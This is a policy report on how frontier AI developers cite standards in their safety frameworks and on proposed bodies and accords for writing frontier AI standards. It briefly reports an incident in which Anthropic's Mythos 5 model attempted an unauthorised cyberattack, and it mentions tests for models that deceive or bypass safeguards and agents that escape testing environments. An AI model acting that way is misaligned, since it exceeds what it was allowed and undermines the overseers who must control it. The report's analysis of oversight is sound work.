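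| OpenAI, on security | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | "aligned with" | No | SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification |
| Google DeepMind, on its general approach | Other developers' frameworks, Frontier Model Forum reports, a METR page, UK government guidance | "informed by" | No | None |
| Google DeepMind, on security | RAND's security levels | "in line with" | Links to the report, with page numbers | Explains which part it uses, but offers no outside check against the levels |
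| xAI, on risk management | NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | "references" | No | xAI's own annual review |
| xAI, on security | NIST SP 800-171 | "based on" | Revision 3 | SOC 2 Type II evaluations |

Google DeepMind cites no ISO or NIST document. OpenAI and xAI cite the same two documents on AI risk, but neither identifies which clauses it uses. Each could fix this with a short table that links every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 to the relevant part of its framework and explains any gaps.

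Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA also publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements* compares the 2025 versions by what the companies do about risk, and its list of shared elements has no entry for standards. The comparison of practices below therefore includes those four companies.

### A loose citation and a precise one

OpenAI answers the standards clause in two sentences. It says first that "emerging national and international AI risk management standards" inform its approach, along with frontier safety laws, and then mentions METR's proposal and industry best practices. The passage refers to all three of California's categories but omits the word "consensus". It doesn't identify anything OpenAI does because of ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework.

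In OpenAI's framework, "informed by" commits the company to little more than "we take X into account" would. If OpenAI had no statement of applicability, the list of chosen controls that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, it would not conform to the standard, but its framework would still be accurate.

OpenAI's framework still defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. It also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless the company adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. Outsiders can examine these promises, but they can't tell whether any of them came from a standard.

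Google DeepMind cites RAND much more precisely. It explains in a footnote that its security levels correspond to RAND's goals and principles, not to the benchmarks. It also gives the relevant pages, so a reader can look up which attackers each level is meant to stop.

Since version 3.0, the company has also raised the security level it recommends for its first thresholds in biology, cyberattacks and manipulation from SL2 to "Security Level 2+". The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which brings it closer to RAND's SL3. The additional measures "may include" background checks, a dedicated team for insider risks and simulated attacks by skilled adversaries.

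Google DeepMind hasn't promised to reach the recommended level in every case. It can accept a model's security risk if it judges the existing protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If a rival protected an equally capable model only to SL2, Google DeepMind could do the same without breaking its framework. It could also accept the risk if it decided that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweighed it.

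The reader knows what security Level 2+ means but not whether a particular model has it. Google DeepMind says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but it doesn't offer an independent assessment against RAND's levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security level but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

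### From mention to certification

The verbs in these passages form a rough scale, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. Mention. xAI "references" the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. This establishes that the company knows about them.
2. Influence. OpenAI's approach is "informed by" the same two documents. The company claims they affected its decisions, but not which decisions.
3. Basis. xAI's security standards are "based on" NIST SP 800-171. The company started from the document and may have changed or left out some requirements.
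4. Alignment. OpenAI's security programme is "aligned with" four ISO standards. Its practices broadly match them, though it may not meet every requirement.
5. Conformity. A company that "conforms to" a standard meets every requirement that applies to it. None of the passages in the table goes this far.
6. Certification. An outside body has confirmed that the company conforms, within a stated scope. OpenAI reports certification to ISO 27001, and Anthropic has a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001.

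SOC 2 reports belong near the top of the scale, although they contain an accounting firm's opinion and are not certificates.

The middle of the scale is less certain, because companies use "based on" and "aligned with" loosely. A careful explanation can also matter more than the phrase a company chooses. Google DeepMind's "in line with" comes with page numbers and an explicit exception, so it is more informative than OpenAI's "aligned with", which covers four standards in one sentence. Two of those four, ISO 27018 and ISO 27701, are about protecting personal data and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

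An outsider can check a claim at the top of the scale, for example by looking up the certificate that Anthropic has posted, but a claim of "informed by" offers nothing comparable to look up.

The strongest claims mostly concern security because companies can hire auditors to check it. No company can get a certificate for its biological capability thresholds, since no certifiable standard sets them. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers AI management, but under that standard each organisation chooses its own risk criteria. A company could therefore move from the first step to the sixth without changing its thresholds.

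A numerical limit in a company's own framework can be easier to check than a cited standard. The December 2025 version of xAI's framework set two such limits for deployment. xAI's system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The model also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. The second limit was lenient, but outsiders could try to repeat the test because MASK comes from a published paper.

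In the June 2026 version, xAI gives no such figures in its sections on these risks. It describes using benchmarks but states no passing score. It still mentions the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and still states that it integrates standards into its benchmarks and safeguards. It is unclear what this means, because neither document contains a benchmark for dangerous capabilities. In the December version, xAI gave the example of aligning a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with "biosecurity consensus", but it has since removed that example.

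Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned about this kind of change a few weeks before the law took effect, arguing that a company could discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy. California requires companies to publish a justification for material modifications. But if a company removes a numerical limit and keeps its references to standards, its framework can look as well supported as before.

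### How companies choose what to cite

The companies give a few reasons for their references, most often the law. OpenAI writes that it designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws. Its legal function decides which factors to consider in the framework's annual review, such as changes in the law and new industry best practices and standards. xAI notes that its terms and its four main risk areas follow the safety chapter of the EU Code, which it has signed.

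In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to link the laws even more closely by treating a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. A company that had already prepared for Europe would then have had little more to do in California. The legislature didn't adopt this proposal, except for a narrower federal route for incident reports, but OpenAI avoids some of the duplicate work by using a single document for both places.

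Google DeepMind applies RAND's levels to models that could accelerate AI research. It admits that RAND didn't design the levels for this purpose, but uses them because they are "the most useful reference in this area". Anthropic got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate partly for commercial reasons, hoping it would give further assurance to partners and the public.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't say that they cite a document because of how it was developed. OpenAI cites an international standard and a proposal by one non-profit in the same passage, without indicating that only the standard went through a consensus process.

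Other explanations are plausible, but the companies don't confirm them. OpenAI and xAI probably cite SOC 2 because business customers commonly ask suppliers for SOC 2 reports, so the companies would need them with or without California's law. Vague verbs may also reflect legal advice to limit the commitments a company could breach.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum only partly explains which developers cite its documents. Google helped to found the Forum, and Google DeepMind links to its technical reports. OpenAI is also a founder, but it mentions the Forum only as a possible source of feedback on risks. xAI isn't listed as a member on the Forum's website, yet it cited the Forum's best practices in December 2025. By June 2026 it had dropped that reference from the passage, without explaining why.

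Developers also cite one another. The first footnote in Google DeepMind's framework links to Anthropic's updates on its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's announcement about California, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI credits METR's original proposal, and METR summarises what the companies have written. This is a normal way for good ideas to spread, but if ten companies copy a practice from one document, their agreement is weaker evidence that the practice works than if each had arrived at it independently.

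### What recurs across twelve policies

METR has tracked these similarities since August 2024, when it compared the first three policies. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies and records which of nine elements each policy includes. The table gives METR's totals and the totals for eight large developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The other four companies are Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

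| Element | All twelve | The eight large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | 8 |
| Accountability measures | 12 | 8 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 8 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 7 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 7 |
| When or how often to test | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 6 |
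| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | 6 |

The eight large developers agree with one another more than the whole group does, which would matter if a court took "industry" to mean only the companies that California's law covers. Seven of the eight have policies that include capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, while NVIDIA's includes neither.

Some of these figures are already out of date. METR found that xAI's 2025 policy did not specify how often to test or under what conditions to halt development. In its June 2026 framework, xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will go ahead with developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Both changes follow the EU Code closely.

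The companies' practices also differ greatly in ways the entries don't show. METR quotes each company's threshold for biological or chemical weapons, and the table summarises five of them.

| Developer and level | Whom the model helps | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain weapons and deploy them |
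| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, first outcome | Actors with low or moderate skill | Get known weapons of medium impact |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people with moderate skill, such as a science education | Develop a novel threat (experts) or a known one (people with moderate skill) |

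A model that helped a chemistry graduate make a known poison capable of killing about a dozen people would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, because the threat is known and the graduate has only a basic background. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on the scale of the expected harm, which requires an estimate of how many people would try and how often they would succeed. The model might instead reach the lower "tracked" level that Google DeepMind now has for harm that is significant but not severe. The two companies could therefore classify the model differently even if they agreed on what it can do.

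Companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as models improve, so a newer model doesn't look harmless just because its competitors are also dangerous.

But Google DeepMind uses a moving baseline when it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can consider whether another company has already released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. If one has, a model could cross the threshold and still be acceptable to release, because attackers could use the competitor's model instead.

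In *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the choice of baseline as an open question that "may benefit from harmonized practices". It adds that deciding which risks are worth accepting requires public discussion and input from a wide range of people. Six of the eight large developers belong to the Forum, so any of them would struggle to claim an industry consensus on where its thresholds should be.

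Security rules also vary. Google DeepMind names a security level for each threshold. OpenAI lists measures, such as encryption and requiring several people to approve access to the weights, without tying them to its tiers. In December, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. In June, it promised to maintain a documented goal that also covers state-sponsored attackers, but it no longer stated that its current measures were sufficient against any attacker.

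### One document for two laws

METR's example framework shows how a company could write a single document for California and the EU. METR marks which passages it derived from the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, which it derived from California's law, and which come directly from neither. The framework's stated aim is to meet or exceed both sets of requirements, and a footnote to that statement quotes California's standards clause.

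The parts that come from neither source include example methods for carrying out the Code's commitments. The Code requires measurable tiers of risk but leaves the measurements to the company. In the August 2025 version, METR proposed a cyber tier for a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. In the November version, METR suggested running quick tests each time effective compute doubles, and left a space for the developer to justify its choice of trigger points. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that usually accounts for more efficient training methods.

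So the laws provide most of the headings, and the developer has to fill in the details that determine how cautious it will be. A standard would be most useful for those details. If ten developers copied METR's framework and inserted ten different tests, METR could count all ten as having capability thresholds.

METR also warns that it doesn't believe its example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer that copied the example without improving it might therefore meet California's requirements, which call only for a description, but break the EU Code's commitment to a state-of-the-art framework.

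OpenAI uses a joint document for California and Europe. The text is the company's whole framework in California but only a public summary of its framework in Europe. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the unredacted European version, which may explain more about how OpenAI uses ISO/IEC 42001. Californian readers have only the summary, which doesn't explain what "informed by" means in practice.

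### Whether recurrence makes an industry consensus

A developer could argue that if eight large competitors all follow a practice, the industry has accepted it. California's legislature reasoned similarly when it called publishing frameworks an industry best practice because the major developers already did it. On this view, METR's count is the best available evidence of consensus, and waiting for a formal vote would make the clause on industry-consensus best practices almost useless.

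Developers can appeal to industry consensus for practices that are specific enough to compare. OpenAI and xAI both encrypt their weights and control who can access them. Google DeepMind also uses access controls, and all eight large developers include some security for model weights. A company that promises to limit access to its weights can reasonably call this an industry-consensus practice. It would have a much weaker case for saying the same about SL2+ or any other particular security level.

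A company's reasons for adopting a practice also matter. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered manipulation as a threat. By mid-2026, OpenAI and xAI had added it too. Both companies say their frameworks follow the EU Code, which makes manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, so the additions may reflect compliance with the Code rather than a growing consensus.

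OpenAI's text suggests that the company isn't fully convinced. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand. If most developers tested for manipulation before release only because the Code required it, the practice would be common, but they would not necessarily agree with it. OpenAI's objection, if the company kept it up, could also count as opposition on a substantial issue under Guide 2's definition of consensus.

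A developer can make a good case for consensus if most leading companies describe the same action in similar detail, at least some of them adopted it before any law required it, and none of them disputes its value. Restricting access to model weights probably meets these criteria. Halting deployment comes close, since seven of the eight companies have set conditions for it. But those conditions depend on each company's own view of acceptable risk, so they could lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

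Some recommendations in frameworks are proposals rather than accepted practice. Google DeepMind, for example, says that the security levels it recommends, including SL4 for the most dangerous models, will be of limited use to society unless everyone applies them. A competitor that cited these levels as an existing consensus would be misreading the framework.

### Outside assessments and a complaint against OpenAI

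Assessments of the frameworks have focused mainly on their quality. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It concluded that the frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or left unclear who makes the final decision. The institute described Anthropic's as comparatively detailed and credited the company with committing to third-party audits.

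Researchers have also scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, which suggests that companies can cite established risk-management standards and still fall far short of how those industries manage risk. California's law sets no minimum quality for frameworks, so a low score doesn't mean that a company has broken it.

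Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework. Officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument was about what OpenAI had promised in its own words. A watchdog would find it much harder to bring a similar complaint based on ISO/IEC 42001, because the framework OpenAI published three months later says only that the standard informed its approach.

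## New bodies proposed to write frontier AI standards

Developers can cite standards loosely partly because no formal standard defines how dangerous a frontier model must be to fail. In 2026, companies, governments and politicians proposed several new ways to write such standards. The main industry plan is a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up together.

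### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested that the United States create a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need leading researchers and a lot of computing power.

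The process would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any developer whose model scores above certain thresholds becomes a "Frontier Lab", whatever its size or nationality.
2. The developer voluntarily shares each new frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It also looks for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards.
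4. Once the tests have proved reliable, developers have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States.

Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would update its tests often, perhaps every three months at first. Eventually it would write "held-out" tests, which developers can't see in advance and so can't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

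Hassabis doesn't specify what result would count as a failure. Under his proposal, a separate body would eventually decide this for all developers, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code leave it to each developer.

The board's independence is also uncertain. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based partly on an interview, describes a board with an independent majority. The proposal itself says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, so a board with two independent members out of fifteen would fit that description.

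The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the idea, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point for discussions, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The article also points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A ban on untested releases would affect companies that sell to American customers, but it would be hard to enforce against model weights that anyone can download from a foreign server.

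### From federal oversight to an industry plan

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

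Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a federal role, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, as Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. She also summarises later reports that the proposed authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

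ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes the main task more narrowly, as establishing practical benchmarks for the safety commitments the three companies have already made in public. This difference could matter because companies could keep their different thresholds under such benchmarks but not under a common pass mark.

The companies were still considering whether the authority should test models itself. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders.

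The authority doesn't appear to have launched by early December 2026. Its voting rules, membership terms and enforcement powers were not public, so only the plan can be assessed.

### How closely the authority would resemble FINRA

FINRA is private and funded by the industry, but it operates under federal securities law and the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The table compares it with Hassabis's proposal and the plan the companies reportedly adopted.

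| Subject | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Reported industry plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join | Voluntary review at first, then compulsory for US releases | Three founders, with no known duty on anyone else |
| Rule approval | The SEC publishes most proposed rules for comment and can reject them | Federal oversight, but no procedure for approving rules | No government approval |
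| Discipline | Fines, suspensions and expulsion, with appeals to the SEC and then the courts | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not public |
| Oversight | The SEC inspects FINRA and can change its rules or revoke its registration | A federal role, but no named supervisor | None |

FINRA gets most of its power from compulsory membership. A broker that resigns or is expelled generally can't continue to deal with the public, so it can't leave just to avoid an expensive rule. If membership in an AI standards authority were voluntary, a developer could leave and still release its model.

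Industry funding doesn't necessarily make a regulator weak. FINRA also depends on it, but brokers have to keep paying whether or not they like FINRA's decisions. If three companies each paid a third of the new authority's budget, however, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share after failing a test.

SEC supervision also protects the companies that FINRA regulates. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. If Congress later banned models that failed the new authority's tests, a developer could raise a similar objection unless a public agency reviewed the results.

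A coordinated slowdown without a government supervisor would be especially risky under antitrust law. Courts have shielded some of the securities industry's self-regulatory rules from antitrust claims partly because the SEC supervises them. Three competitors that agreed among themselves to delay their products would have no comparable protection, even if they acted for good reasons.

The comparison with FINRA also doesn't help show that the authority's standards would be consensus standards. Federal law makes FINRA's rules binding on brokers, whether or not they agree with them. A private authority without that legal backing could gain some legitimacy from an open consensus process, but the companies haven't published one.

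### What the authority would need to pass the five tests

To pass the openness test, the authority would have to let other developers, researchers and affected industries take part in writing its standards. This should include companies whose models are below the frontier threshold, because a small developer that is exempt this year might have to follow the rules next year, after its larger competitors had written them.

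An independent majority would help with balance but might not be enough. On a twelve-seat board with seven independent members, developers could hold the other five seats, or 42 per cent, which is more than ANSI's customary limit of a third. The authority would also need to define "independent", for example by deciding whether a professor with a large research grant from Google qualifies.

Frequent updates would make due process difficult. If the authority revised its tests every three months and allowed 45 days for comments, it would have about six weeks left to write the draft, deal with objections and vote. To avoid this, it could use the full consensus process only for the main requirements, such as which abilities to test and what result is too dangerous, and let its staff update individual questions. The held-out questions would have to stay secret anyway, but outsiders could still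 debate the pass mark.

Appeals would have to be quick, because a developer could fail a test days before a planned release. Outsiders would also need a way to appeal. A biosecurity researcher, for instance, might have evidence that the authority didn't follow its own procedure when it passed a model. The people who hear appeals shouldn't work for the developer or its competitors.

A majority vote by the board wouldn't establish consensus, but the authority could support a claim of consensus by publishing the votes, the main objections and its replies.

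### The White House accord

Five days after the report about the industry plan, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no legal penalty.

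The White House met the companies on 3 December and announced some dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also agreed to announce a process for introducing controls, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they committed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls". They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

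These internal standards don't meet Guide 2's definition of a standard, and the six signatories could each adopt a different set of controls and still keep their promise. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies may hire auditors a month before finishing the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

The accord also has no shared rules for auditors, according to *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor. The commentary argues that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but the argument is sound. If one firm offers to spend three months examining a company's controls and another offers to approve them in a week, the company has a reason to hire the second. The proposed authority could help if it certified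 auditors and specified what they must examine.

The libertarian Cato Institute is more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves some questions unanswered. The deadlines do let the public ask in February whether each company hired an auditor, whom it hired and what the auditor had access to.

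A signatory could also make its promises enforceable in California by including them in its safety framework, though the accord doesn't require this.

### The UK programme and the Paris call

On 12 October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post giving its view of the challenges facing frontier developers. AISI is part of the British government but isn't a regulator, so any practices it recommends would be government guidance. It could later contribute them to a standards committee, whose members would decide whether to adopt them.

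AISI has the advantage of doing its own experiments. Later in October, it reported that filtering dangerous material out of training data worked well for protein models with downloadable weights, although further training might undo the effect. A committee could use this finding to require any developer relying on data filtering to test whether further training restores the dangerous ability. AISI has also investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attempted an unauthorised cyberattack during an incident at the institute, and that investigation could inform standards on testing AI agents.

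The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched on 4 December, are much more general. One principle is that developers and the organisations using their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". An auditor would have difficulty judging what is "proportionate". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), executives from six large technology companies attended the launch, but the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, also backed the principles.

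The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November, commits its signatories to developing and following common technical standards. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that six countries signed it: Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong.

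The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta haven't signed the call. It is also unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. Signatories can't follow common standards until somebody writes them, so the call may have the most effect if they bring a joint proposal to ISO/IEC or another standards body.

### Standards set by government

Some politicians and companies want public agencies to set the requirements. US Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would have NIST write risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The standards would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape secure testing environments. Government testers and independent experts would examine models continuously, and auditors would verify that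 developers had met the federal requirements before release.

NIST would need to be more specific than it is in its existing guidance, which lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. If NIST only told companies to follow their own criteria, compulsory audits would have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

Anthropic has also called for government legal powers, even though it is helping to create the private authority. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* describes a proposal the company published in June that would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns more than $500 million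 a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Outside experts would review each developer's safety assessment and could say publicly whether they agreed with it.

The main argument for government-set levels is that the public bears much of the risk. A company gets most of the profit from releasing a model early, while an attack the model makes possible could kill people who have never used it. Technical experts can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable for the model's benefits. A legislature or an agency accountable to it has a better claim to make that choice.

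However, government control doesn't guarantee an open process. In June, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The White House doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts the case for reviewing models before release but argues that the government should publish its thresholds and timelines. She compares this with export controls on encryption, where the government published the relevant key lengths but kept its assessment methods secret. Semafor's columnist replies that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody can truly certify a model as safe. The columnist also says that information about offensive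 hacking abilities could be strategically valuable. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but the government could still tell developers which models need a review and how long it will take.

Congress hasn't passed any of the proposals for mandatory audits or testing. In late November, Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* listed ideas from bipartisan bills that had not yet become law, including independent audits, evaluations before release and powers to suspend dangerous systems.

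California has considered a route between government control and self-regulation. As introduced in 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate trustworthy private organisations to write technical requirements for AI models and certify models against them. Developers of certified models would have received some protection in lawsuits. The bill has changed since it was introduced, so this description may not apply to later versions.

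### What happens when a model fails

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, but the developer still wants to release it next month. The table shows how much each route could affect that decision.

| Route | Who writes the requirements | Who votes | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposal | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | Probably its board | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nothing compulsory at first, then no US release |
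| Reported industry plan | The new authority | Not public | Certified auditors, and perhaps the authority | Not public |
| White House accord | Each company | No joint vote | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| UK best practice | AISI | No formal vote | Nobody has a duty to check | No legal penalty |
| Paris call | The signatories, though they have yet to agree on standards | No known procedure | Some independent testers | Unclear |
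| US government review | A group led by the National Security Agency | No public vote | The government | No published rule |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | No outside vote | Government testers and independent auditors | Developers must meet the safeguards before release |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Government, through legislation | Legislators | Outside evaluators and government | The government can block release and impose penalties |

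Under the accord, the company's internal standards could allow the release, and the company could legally ignore an outside auditor's objection. Under the first stage of Hassabis's proposal, the company would get an independent test result but could still release the model. Only the compulsory version of his proposal and the government routes would let someone outside the company stop the release, and none of these has a published threshold for hacking ability.

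The voluntary routes can still be useful without consequences of their own, because customers might refuse to buy a model that had failed an independent test, and insurers might charge more to cover it. But customers and insurers can react only if they hear about the result, so a voluntary authority that kept failures confidential would give up one of its few means of influence.

### The dispute over self-regulation

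Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he said the dispute is about who writes the rules, who takes part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". For example, a founder could propose a test that costs $20 million to run. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay for it, but a smaller competitor might have to delay its model by months.

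Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses this objection, because most small companies wouldn't have to take the test, but it doesn't help a company about to cross the threshold. Shared testing facilities or revenue-based fees would help more, provided smaller developers also had a say in the rules.

According to Stan, Bill Gates has made the broader criticism that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. Like the Frontier Model Forum's members, the three founders have an incentive to choose requirements they already meet. They might do this without dishonesty, by treating their existing safeguards as the normal level of caution.

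Supporters can reply that the government may not be ready to test AI models itself. According to ETV Bharat, people in the industry worry that the federal centre for testing AI lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. A body with industry funding could hire more specialists and buy more computing power. This is a good argument for industry to pay for testing, but companies could also do that through compulsory fees to a public agency.

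Supporters also have recent evidence that government action can be erratic. An export-control order stopped Anthropic from offering its most powerful models for 19 days in June, and Axios reports that there were no established rules for negotiating their release. A private authority with published tests could be more predictable, but it couldn't prevent another such order unless the government agreed to accept its results. That would require the kind of federal role the companies failed to get.

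Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat. This fits Meta's decision to sign the White House accord, which lets companies write their own standards. His approach keeps a few competitors from controlling the rules and lets companies try different methods. But it offers much less protection if one company is careless, because someone could use that company's model to attack people who aren't its customers.

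Although Cohere made this criticism, it also signed the Paris call, which commits it to developing and following common standards. A consensus that includes smaller developers may therefore be possible, but the three founders would have to let those developers help write the standards before asking them to comply.
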